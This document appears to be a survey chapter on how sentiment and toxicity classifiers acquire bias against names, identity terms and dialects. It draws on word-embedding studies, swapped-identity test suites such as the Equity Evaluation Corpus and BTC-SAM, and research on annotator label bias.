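Changing "Emily" to "Shaniqua" lowers the score by 2.70, about two-thirds of the drop from "okay" to "sucks". The score is an average over the sentence's four words, so the scores of the two names must differ by about 10.8. In a 20-word text, the same swap would change the average by only 0.54, so short texts are affected most. The cuisine scores resemble a problem Speer had earlier found in practice, where a similar method rated Mexican restaurants lower for no good reason.

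Nobody had labeled Shaniqua or Mexican food as negative. The classifier was trained on labeled words such as "easygoing" and "unpopular", and from these it learned a direction in the embedding space that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Every word with an embedding has a position along that direction, so the classifier also scores names that were not in its training data. In the blond-hair case, using gender reduced the training loss. Here, by contrast, the names were not in the labeled data, so they did not affect the loss, and the 95% accuracy did not measure how the classifier scored them.

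Speer tried adding 800 neutral words to the classifier's training examples, with a strong weight on predicting neutrality, in case a lack of such words explained the bias. The results changed little.

Speer also compared the sentiment scores of 153 names, sorted into White, Black, Hispanic and Arab or Muslim groups. The F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, was 13.0. Group membership accounted for about 21% of the variance in the scores, so names within a group still differed widely. With word2vec, another popular set of embeddings, the F-statistic was 15.6, even though word2vec was trained on news articles instead of the open web. It fell to 3.8 with Speer's own embeddings, which included a step to remove such associations.

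### Labeled comments with a skewed mix

The second way names and identity words can pick up a sentiment is through the labels. The best-documented case comes from toxic-comment detection. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The models were neural networks that could use word order and context.

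Some identity terms were much more common in toxic comments than in comments overall. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two frequencies is also the factor by which the presence of the term raises the share of toxic comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test sample were toxic. If the same share holds for the training data, the frequencies imply the figures in the last column:

| Identity term | Frequency in toxic comments | Frequency in all comments | Ratio | Implied toxic share of comments with the term |
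|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 | 6% |

The figures for rare terms are rough, since 0.03% of the comments is fewer than 40, but the skew for "gay" is clear. The raters may have judged all of these comments correctly, so this problem differs from annotators misreading a dialect as rude. The model still learns that the word predicts toxicity because the two are correlated in this sample.

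By the same arithmetic, only about 270 of the more than 115,000 harmless comments in the data contained the word "gay". Dixon and colleagues explain that errors on so few counterexamples did little in training to make the model distinguish between contexts. Their early models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Slides from Data Council, a technology conference, show scores of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for a plain definition of a Muslim. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a brief, harmless statement about identity resembled them in both length and wording.

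To measure the false positives, Dixon and colleagues inserted identity terms into harmless and abusive template sentences, which gave them 77,000 examples. They added up how far the false positive rate for each term lay from the overall rate:

$$\sum_{t}\left|FPR-FPR_t\right|.$$

The sum was 74.13 for the original model. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to correct the imbalance for particular terms, reduced it to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.72. This is good evidence that the skew caused part of the problem, though most of the variation remained.

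An ordinary test on general comments would not have exposed this. The original model had a 96.0% chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and the corrected model had a 95.9% chance.

A model can also misjudge a name because it has no information about it. Speer's later ConceptNet post, *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, reports that Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service, gave higher toxicity scores to names such as "DeShawn". The Perspective team attributed this to how it handled words outside the model's vocabulary, because the vocabulary happened to include all the typically white names. If so, the immediate cause was too little data on names like "DeShawn" rather than a learned link between those names and abuse. The association test misses such names because Caliskan and colleagues had to drop the ones that were too rare in the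 web text.

### Google's sentiment service in 2017

These problems also appeared in a commercial product, Google's Cloud Natural Language service, which opened for public trial in July 2016 and rated the sentiment of a text from −1 to 1. In October 2017, Motherboard's *Google’s Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* reported that the service rated "I'm Christian" as positive, "I'm a Sikh" as more positive, and "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative. The service also rated statements about being homosexual or a gay black woman as negative, and a statement about being a dog as neutral. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) repeated the test with a simpler public version and got 0 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual".

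Google apologised. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the company tried to avoid bias but didn't always succeed, and that it would correct this case and was working on its models more broadly. Google declined to explain how it had trained the service.

A handful of sentences chosen by journalists can't establish how often the service erred, but the problem was not uniform, because Motherboard found that personal names and genders reliably scored neutral. Outsiders didn't know what the training data contained, so they could not tell whether the negative scores came from embeddings, labeled texts or both. Motherboard offered one clue, which was that hate sites tended to write "Jew" where news sites more often wrote "Jewish", so the two words appear in different contexts even though they refer to the same people.

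### What changes when a model reads context

GloVe gives a word the same embedding in every sentence, while modern language models recompute the embedding at each layer using the other words in the text. In principle, this lets a model distinguish "gay" used as an insult from "gay" in the name of a film festival, and base a sentence's sentiment on the word "brilliant" regardless of who the sentence is about.

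However, these models gain their abilities through pretraining, where they learn to predict words in huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. This includes predicting the words near a group's name, so the associations found in older embeddings still help lower the loss. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for examining such text directly. It finds mentions of demographic groups in Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied the text for GloVe, and classifies how favourably each passage describes the group. One weakness is that the classifier may have some of the same associations it is supposed to measure.

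*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked how models inherit bias, using more than 780 copies saved at different points in training. Each copy was tested on pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. A score above 50% means the model favours the stereotype more often. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of pretraining, while general language ability was also improving quickly.

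They then checked whether the preferences followed the model's own training text. For two words *u* and *v*, pointwise mutual information compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v)=\log\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}.$$

The model tended to prefer the stereotyped wording more strongly where that wording had the stronger association in the text. This correlation was absent before training but consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards in both models examined, after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length.

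This does not prove that co-occurrence alone causes the preference. In a separate comparison of models trained on 25 mixtures of text, changing the sources had uneven effects. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks.

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Yahia and colleagues tested whether this later training replaces the associations learned in pretraining. They added noise to the identity word, which disrupted the model's preference, then restored the original internal values at one position and layer and measured how much of the preference returned. In the instruction-trained model, values copied from the pretrained version restored about as much of the preference as the model's own values did, so the later training had evidently left the representation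 largely in place. It changed the strength of preferences only modestly, and sometimes increased it. Preferences about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

### Measuring sentiment inside language models

The sentence pairs in that study measure stereotypes, which need not be positive or negative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to sentiment in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, which updates the 2017 method. They trained a linear classifier on the models' internal representations of the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues, much as Speer had done with a longer list. Other words' positions along the resulting direction correlated with human ratings at between 0.75 and 0.87 in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

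They then wrote phrases of the form "A ... person", filling the gap with twelve descriptions of race, religion, age and other characteristics. "Person" is neutral, so any movement of its embedding along the pleasant–unpleasant direction when the description changes must come from the context. This could not happen in GloVe, where the embedding for "person" never changes. Context can therefore spread an association from an identity word to its neighbours as well as suppress it.

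When the researchers asked the models to review the phrase for stereotypes, the variance of these movements fell by between 73% and 88%, depending on the model, which means the typical movement shrank by about half to two-thirds. In every model, however, some categories showed larger differences after the review. Phrases with twelve descriptions in a row are also unlike ordinary writing.

Researchers have not found a single place in a model where such associations are stored. *BiasEdit* (2025) traced gender and race bias in GPT-2, an older model, largely to the lower layers and attributed it to memorised co-occurrences. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) located negative sentiment in early layers and positive sentiment in middle to late ones.

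Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, studied why four models continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". The connections that contributed most to this difference were concentrated in middle to late layers, and they changed with further training. Altering these connections shrank the difference more than altering random ones, but it also made the models substantially worse at general language tasks, as one would expect if a model learns its associations together with the rest of the language.

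An association inside a model does not always affect the model's output. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared how Mistral-7B, an open model, represents demographic groups with how those groups answered real opinion surveys. The distances between groups inside the model matched the real differences quite well, with corrected correlations of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in a prompt changed the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of its prediction error. This study tested survey prediction rather than sentiment analysis, and none of these studies looked inside the largest models now in use. A swapped-identity test is needed to find out whether an association affects a sentiment score.

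## What tests with swapped identities found in sentiment systems

A swapped-identity test needs only a system's output, so outsiders can run one even when the developer keeps the training data secret. If the two versions of a text get different scores, the changed words caused the difference, regardless of how the model learned to associate them with a sentiment.

### From one sentence pair to a verdict

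In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of test sentences that many later studies reuse. The sentences come from 11 templates with gaps, such as "The conversation with … was …". Filling the first gap with "my mom" or "my dad" and the second with "heartbreaking" produces two sentences that differ in one word.

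Each template has a gap for a person, which any of 60 expressions can fill. Forty are first names, ten for each combination of gender and race (typically African American or typically European American), and the other 20 form pairs such as "my sister" and "my brother". Seven templates also have a gap for one of 20 emotion words, which gives 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 sentences. The other four templates, such as "I saw … in the market", contain no emotion word and add 240 sentences, for a total of 8,640.

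Suppose a system rates how positive a text is from 0 to 1, and gives the sentence about the mother 0.24 and the one about the father 0.21. The difference Δ is 0.03. One pair could be a quirk, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs for gender. For each of the 144 combinations of template and emotion word, they used the ten pairs of phrases, plus one comparison between the average score for female names and the average for male names. They then applied a paired *t*-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error:

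$$t=\frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{n}},$$

where *s*<sub>Δ</sub> is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* the number of pairs. For race they had 144 comparisons, each between the average score for the 20 African American names and the average for the 20 European American ones.

They tested each of 219 systems for gender bias and for race bias, 438 tests in all. At the usual 5% level, about 22 of these would give a positive result by chance even if no system was biased. They therefore counted a difference as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

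A statistically significant difference can still be tiny. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.03, a mean shift of 0.003 over 1,584 pairs would pass this strict test. The test measures how consistently a system favours one group, so the size of the shift has to be assessed separately.

### The 219 systems of 2018

The systems were entries in SemEval-2018, a research competition in which 50 teams predicted the emotions in tweets. Each entry rated either the intensity of one emotion or how positive the text was, always from 0 to 1. The teams ran their systems on the corpus without knowing its purpose. The table shows how many entries gave significantly higher scores to each group:

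| Rating | Entries | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Positivity | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

Of the entries, 76% favoured one gender and 85% favoured one race. The pattern was more uniform for race than for gender. Most systems gave African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and gave European American names higher scores for joy and positivity. This agrees with the associations Caliskan and colleagues had found in word embeddings. The pattern for gender was mixed, since systems that scored women higher outnumbered those that scored men higher on both anger and positivity.

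The differences were mostly small, averaging at most 0.03 in the systems with a significant gender or race shift. For example, 29 systems rated European American names as more positive, and where they scored those names higher, the average gap was 0.011. The largest gap for any pair in any system was 0.34. The race figures would probably be larger for individual names, because averaging over 20 names evens out the differences between them.

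On anger, the scores of the 12 systems without a significant shift still moved by about 0.04 when the gender changed, roughly twice as much as those of the systems with a significant shift. The scores moved in both directions, so the changes cancelled out on average. Most of these 12 systems also did poorly on the competition's real tweets, so they seem to have been erratic rather than fair.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not trace the causes because they lacked details of each team's data. However, they had trained a simple baseline classifier on only the competition's labeled tweets. Its race differences spanned less than 0.002, and on positivity they favoured African American names, the reverse of the usual pattern. The labeled tweets therefore probably contributed little to the race pattern, and the embeddings and word lists that many teams added are the likelier source.

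### Other attributes and other languages

In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) took 121 real sentences from a community of older bloggers that described people or ageing as "old", "older" or "oldest". They substituted the matching form of "young" and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. They report that the ratio of positive to neutral results was 1.66 times as high for the "young" versions.

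The 1.66 figure is the estimate for tools that rely on word lists and that their developers validated on text from outside social media, because the regression allows the effect to vary with the type of tool. For tools trained on labeled text, the estimate is 1.66 × 0.59 = 0.98, or practically no effect. When Díaz and colleagues analysed the tools one by one, only 4 of the 15 were significantly more likely to rate the "young" sentences positive.

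These tools return only "negative", "neutral" or "positive", which can hide smaller shifts. Díaz and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the tweets used to build one of the 15 tools and examined the probabilities it gave each label. Replacing "old" with "young" raised the average probability of a positive label by 0.067. When they left out the 13,781 training tweets that contained either word, the gap fell to 0.006, so the classifier had learned the difference from the labels on those tweets.

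**Disability.** In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with phrases such as "a deaf person". They scored the results with Google's sentiment service, which Motherboard had tested three years earlier. On the service's scale from −1 to 1, scores fell by an average of 0.04 with phrases that disability guidelines recommend and 0.06 with phrases that the guidelines advise against.

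The average alone is weak evidence of bias, because even "a person without a disability" lowered the score by 0.05. Part of the drop may come from replacing a pronoun with a long phrase. The results for particular disabilities are stronger evidence. The recommended phrase for a person with Down's syndrome lowered the score by 0.14, and the phrases for people who use wheelchairs or walk with a limp lowered it by 0.11, while those for deaf and blind people lowered it by only 0.02.

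**Nationality.** In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) tested a sentiment classifier from a family of Twitter models with more than four million downloads a month. A program found the personal names in 8,891 English tweets and replaced them with common names from various countries, making 50 versions of each tweet per country.

Replacing the original names with names from any of the countries, even the United States, made the ratings more negative. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that random names make a tweet slightly unnatural, so the fair comparison is between countries. The gap between the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" fell twice as far with Indian names as with American ones. Polish names reduced the number of positive ratings more than American names did, but added fewer negative ones.

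The direction of the bias also depended on the task, so a name that disadvantages a person in one system may help them in another. In a companion model for emotions, Moroccan names raised the number of tweets classified as angry by 60%, compared with 4% for American names. In a hate-speech model, names from English-speaking countries raised the number of detections by more than 20%, while Moroccan names raised it by only 2%.

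**Non-native English.** A writer's background can affect a sentiment score even if the text never mentions it. Non-native speakers tend to choose English words that resemble words in their first language, so a French speaker may write "fatigue" where a German speaker writes "weariness". Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa tested word choice as a proxy for background in *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis* (2019), using pairs of synonyms in the template "Talking about … made me feel …".

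Zhiltsova and colleagues used four tools based on word lists. The tool with the longest list scored the two synonyms differently in 133 of 292 French pairs and 6 of 32 Spanish pairs. The 45 Italian pairs did not affect any tool's scores, because none of those words were on the lists. The test shows that a choice between synonyms can change a score, but the researchers did not compare whole texts by native and non-native writers, where the effects of many such choices might cancel out.

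Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, worked with native speakers to adapt the templates to Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish. This takes more than translation because, for example, a Spanish adjective may change its ending with the person's gender. They trained models on Amazon reviews to rate texts from 1 to 5, so Δ could range from −4 to 4.

When the model design and amount of data were the same, the models in the other languages generally showed more bias than the English ones, and some of that bias was against men. Simple classifiers trained only on reviews were more biased than models first pretrained on large amounts of general text. The simple German model often went from "very positive" to "very negative" when the person in the text was changed to a member of a minority, while the pretrained one more often went from "neutral" to "negative".

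Some of the German comparisons have the same weakness as the disability test. To test for anti-Turkish bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared "him" with "the Turk", because naming the majority group would have sounded unnatural. The difference therefore combines the effect of mentioning this particular nationality with the effect of mentioning any nationality.

### Test sentences written by language models

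Templates are short and repetitive, and the tester has to think of every stereotype in advance. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, passed most of this work to a language model. The tester supplies only an attribute and the groups to compare, and the language model then works in four steps:

1. It lists ideas that stereotypes link to each group, such as "leader" for men or "nurturer" for women.
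2. It writes sentences about a member of the group that involve these ideas.
3. It rewrites each sentence for the other groups.
4. It produces variants with different words, grammar or topics, and makes some of them negative, because its first drafts are mostly positive.

A filter removed cases in which the rewriting changed nothing. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining sentences by hand and discarded another 635 cases. The final set written with ChatGPT-3.5 has 5,898 test cases containing 23,562 sentences. The sentences average 22 words, compared with 7 in the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

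Kardkovács and colleagues ran the cases on 14 sentiment and emotion models, which they chose by the number of downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A case fails on a model if any two of its versions receive different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart. Every model gets every case, so the overall failure rate is

$$\text{failure rate}=\frac{\text{failures across all models}}{\text{models}\times\text{cases}}.$$

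They calculated the same rate for the Equity Evaluation Corpus and for CrowS-Pairs, a collection of stereotyped sentences written by paid volunteers online:

| Attribute | Equity Evaluation Corpus | CrowS-Pairs | BTC-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.047 | 0.134 | 0.058 |
| Race | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.112 |
| Age | – | 0.131 | 0.110 |
| Nationality | – | 0.112 | 0.144 |
| Religion | – | 0.122 | 0.170 |
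| Sexual orientation | – | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| Disability | – | 0.314 | 0.205 |

The same 14 models failed 5.8% of the new gender cases and 4.7% of the old ones. For race, they failed 11.2% of the new cases and 7.2% of the old ones. The exact values are uncertain, because the paper's results for individual models give higher averages of 11.2% on the new gender cases, 9.2% on the old gender cases and 12.2% on the old race cases.

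The failure rates also depend on how many groups a case compares. A gender case has two versions, so only one pair can fail. A disability case compares up to four groups (six pairs), and a race case up to five (ten pairs). If each pair had an independent 5.8% chance of failing, a case with six pairs would fail 30% of the time. Pairs from the same case are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it could explain much of the difference between 0.058 for gender and 0.205 for disability. It may also explain why race cases fail more often in BTC-SAM than in the older corpus, which compares only two groups.

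Changing the test set can even reverse which of two models appears less biased. A classifier for financial tweets failed 24.6% of the gender cases in the Equity Evaluation Corpus but only 7.2% of those in BTC-SAM. For a popular general Twitter classifier, the failure rate rose from 1.3% to 10.9%.

A failure does not show which group got the worse score, or whether either score was bad. Some of the 14 models return emotions instead of positive and negative labels. One of them labelled a sentence about a middle-aged couple enjoying a concert "admiration" and the same sentence about a teenage couple "joy". This counts as a failure even though both labels are favourable.

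### How far the wording decides the result

Two sentences with the same meaning should lead to the same conclusion about a model. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) checked whether this holds in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* by rewording the seven emotion templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus in 40 ways. For example, they changed "The situation makes … feel …" to "… is feeling … due to the situation". They tested one sentiment model, trained on the data from the 2018 competition, and ran a separate *t*-test for each wording.

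The result changed for 13 of the 40 rewordings. In nine, a significant difference in favour of men disappeared; in three, such a difference appeared; and in one, the model now favoured women. The template behind the "heartbreaking" pair originally showed a significant difference in favour of men, as did three of its six rewordings. The other three showed no significant difference.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that bias measurements from templates are inconsistent. Their counts support a slightly milder conclusion, because 28 of the 40 rewordings favoured men, 11 showed no significant difference, and only one favoured women. Rewording a template often changed whether the difference was significant but rarely reversed its direction. A result from a single template is therefore unreliable, but the overall pattern across many templates is still informative. *The Tail Wagging the Dog (2022)*,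 which tested more models and more varied changes to the test sentences, reports findings consistent with theirs.

Models tested on the BTC-SAM sentences show the same sensitivity. Some models treated "he" and "she" alike in a sentence about someone who was extremely competitive, but not in a variant about someone who "wasn't competitive at all". On average, 51 of the variants with new vocabulary and 8 of those with new grammar revealed a difference in a model that the original sentence had missed. Testing more phrasings therefore finds more failures, so every model in a comparison has to be tested on the same number of phrasings.

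A swap test is fair only if the right answer stays the same after the swap, and some swaps change it. The age test included a blogger's sentence, "Old age is worth waiting for", which makes little sense with "young". A BTC-SAM case pairs a blind student who expresses himself through "tactile" paintings with an autistic student whose paintings are "vibrant". Since "vibrant" is the more positive word, a good model should score the second sentence higher, but the test may count that as a failure. Kardkovács and colleagues themselves list errors of this kind, including a "Friday school" that the language model invented as the Muslim counterpart of Sunday school.

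Manual checks remove some of these cases, but evidently not all. Another approach is to start from text that people wrote, as in the age, disability and nationality tests. *BiasFinder (2021)* automates this by finding a person in an existing text and changing all references to that person together, so that no "she" remains after a woman's name is replaced with a man's. Using real text avoids artificial templates, but the new name may still not fit, as the nationality results suggest.

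A control swap helps with both problems. If exchanging one typically white name for another moves the scores by 0.02 on average, then a difference of 0.02 between a white and a Black name is no evidence of racial bias. The disability test used the phrase "a person without a disability" as its control, which changed what could be concluded from that test's average.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether an average difference below 0.03 has practical consequences. That depends on how the score is used. If a company sends every message that scores below 0.30 to a complaints team, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.03 changes the outcome for 3% of the messages it affects. If the company only reports the average of thousands of reviews, few of which name anyone, the shift makes no visible difference.

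The mean can also understate the harm. A small average doesn't reduce the harm to a person who receives the 0.34 gap, and a longer text may contain several identity terms whose effects add up. But a single name usually has less effect on the score of a long text, as it did in Speer's model. Tests on seven-word sentences can't show which effect is stronger in a particular use.

A model that passes these tests may still be biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues stress that such tests can reveal the biases they are designed to detect but can't rule out others. Most of them also change only the person mentioned in the text, so they can't detect whether a model misreads what members of some group write.

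### Language models as sentiment classifiers

Many users now ask a general language model to rate sentiment instead of training a classifier. *No LLM is Free From Bias (2025)* tested small open models used this way with the Equity Evaluation Corpus. All of them rated emotions as marginally more intense when the person was female. The differences by race varied between models. Mistral 7B gave higher intensities to European American names, Phi-3.5 gave slightly higher ones to African American names, and Llama 8B associated African American names with more anger and fear but less joy and sadness. These results are more mixed than those from 2018, when most systems leaned the same way, but they cover far fewer models.

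Kardkovács and colleagues also tried three prompted language models on their own cases. The average for the 14 dedicated classifiers, calculated from the results for individual models, is shown for comparison:

| Attribute | Phi-3-mini | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B version | Average of 14 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 11.2% |
| Disability | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.4% | 20.5% |
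| Religion | 13.6% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 17.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 19.2% | 21.8% | 9.6% | 17.2% |

The prompted models did much better on gender and disability, but two of the three did worse than the average classifier on sexual orientation. A low failure rate is good only if the model is also accurate, since a model that gave every text the same label would never fail. All the models in these two studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies now offer.

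Larger models did no better in the one study that directly compared model sizes. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and asked seven language models, in six languages, to label the sentiment towards the politician. They measured inconsistency by entropy, which is zero if a sentence gets the same label with every name and rises as the labels vary more.

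The models tended to be too favourable to politicians on the left and too unfavourable to those on the far right, and the larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. This may be because larger models encode more information about each politician, which affects how they classify the sentence. Elbouanani and colleagues made the classifications more reliable, though not fully so, by replacing the real names with invented ones, which fits this explanation. The result may not extend to ordinary first names, which carry much less information.

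Two studies found similar effects in related tasks. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested nine language models on 550 sentences, each in 27 versions with different genders and pronouns. These changes consistently shifted the models' judgments of whether the behaviour described was fair. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between two first names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, gender influenced the choice most, followed by age, the popularity of the name, and race. The preferences varied strongly from one sentence to another.

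## How human labels carry bias into training data

Training a model and measuring its accuracy both require correct answers, unlike a swapped-identity test, which only compares two outputs of the same model. For sentiment, abuse and facial expressions, these answers are usually labels from paid annotators. If annotators mislabel one group's texts or faces more often than another's, a model trained on those labels learns the mistakes, even if every group is well represented in the data.

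### Label error that depends on the group

Let *y* be the true label of a text, with 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "harmless", and let *ỹ* be the label that the annotators gave it. Then

$$\tilde{y} = y + \varepsilon,$$

where the error *ε* is 0 if the annotators are right, 1 if they call a harmless text offensive, and −1 if they call an offensive text harmless. The error rates can differ between groups *g*:

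$$\alpha_g = P(\varepsilon = 1 \mid y=0, g), \qquad \beta_g = P(\varepsilon = -1 \mid y=1, g).$$

If the errors are otherwise random, a model that fits the labels well estimates

$$P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid x, g) = \alpha_g + (1-\alpha_g-\beta_g)\,P(y=1 \mid x, g).$$

Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of one group's harmless texts as offensive and make no other mistakes. If a text from this group has a 37.5% chance of being offensive, the model's estimate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 50%, which reaches the usual threshold. A text from any other group reaches it only when the chance is 50%. Random label error therefore has the same effect as a lower threshold for one group, and collecting more data with the same kind of error doesn't correct it.

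Real labelling errors are often systematic because annotators repeatedly misread the same expressions. A model can then learn the mistakes exactly. For example, a hypothetical test set contains 1,000 tweets in each of two dialects, and 100 in each are truly offensive. The annotators label all of these correctly, but they also mark 180 harmless tweets in dialect A as offensive because they mistake a friendly expression for an insult. The model has learned from its training labels to mark tweets with that expression as offensive too.

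| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly offensive tweets | 100 | 100 |
| Tweets the annotators call offensive | 280 | 100 |
| Tweets the model calls offensive | 280 | 100 |
| Accuracy against the annotators' labels | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy against the true labels | 82% | 100% |
| False positive rate against the annotators' labels | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate against the true labels | 20% | 0% |

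The model gets a perfect score on data not used in training, and a comparison of error rates by dialect shows no disparity. The test can't reveal the problem because its labels contain the same error as the training labels.

This differs from the toxic-comment data, where the word "gay" would have predicted toxicity even if every label had been correct, because comments containing it were more often toxic. The two problems can occur together. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model may learn a link between dialect and abuse even from perfect labels.

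### Dialect and ratings of offensiveness

Researchers have studied this kind of label error most closely for African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Many but not all Black Americans use it, as do some other people. Dialect is therefore a proxy for race, and it can affect a score even when a text contains no identity term. For example, Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

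Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, reported these scores for two sentences taken from an earlier work on African American language use. They also studied two widely used collections of tweets. Crowdworkers had labeled 24,783 tweets in one as hate speech, offensive or neither, and 99,996 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none. A program estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English from its words. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

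They then trained a classifier on each collection and measured how often it wrongly applied these labels to new tweets from the same source:

| Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Abusive (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%). This is possible because nearly all the test tweets in African American English had the label "offensive". The classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets without that label but made errors on only 5.7% of all tweets in the dialect, so at most 12% of those tweets can have lacked the label. The people who built the collection had searched Twitter for terms from a hate-speech database, which helps explain why offensive tweets were so common.

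These false positive rates are measured against the crowdworkers' labels. They leave out harmless tweets that the crowdworkers labeled offensive, so the true rates are probably higher.

Sap and colleagues also ran the first classifier on 56 million other tweets. On average it gave tweets in African American English a 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned English. Among Twitter users who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for White users. This gap may be smaller because many Black users don't write in the dialect, or use it only in some tweets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five labeled collections, and all five tended to classify African American English as abusive more often than standard English.

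None of this proves that the labels are wrong, since the tweets in one dialect might really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of annotators. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the likely race of its author. The table shows how often annotators answered "yes" for tweets in African American English:

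| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All these declines were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The text stayed the same, so the difference must come from what the annotators knew or were thinking about. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) concludes that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text.

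However, the two informed groups also read in their instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. Some annotators may have followed this hint, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on context and instructions, but it doesn't show which set of labels is right. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) also warns that telling annotators about race may encourage their biases instead of suppressing them.

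### Annotators' own beliefs

Labels may depend on annotators' beliefs as well as their knowledge. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) tested this in two online studies in the United States. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were, then answered questions about their attitudes. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, as in an ordinary labeling project.

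People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They also rated posts in African American English as more racist. Accounts of the study often repeat this second result, but the correlation was only 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. Attitudes had no significant association with how offensive people found the posts in African American English.

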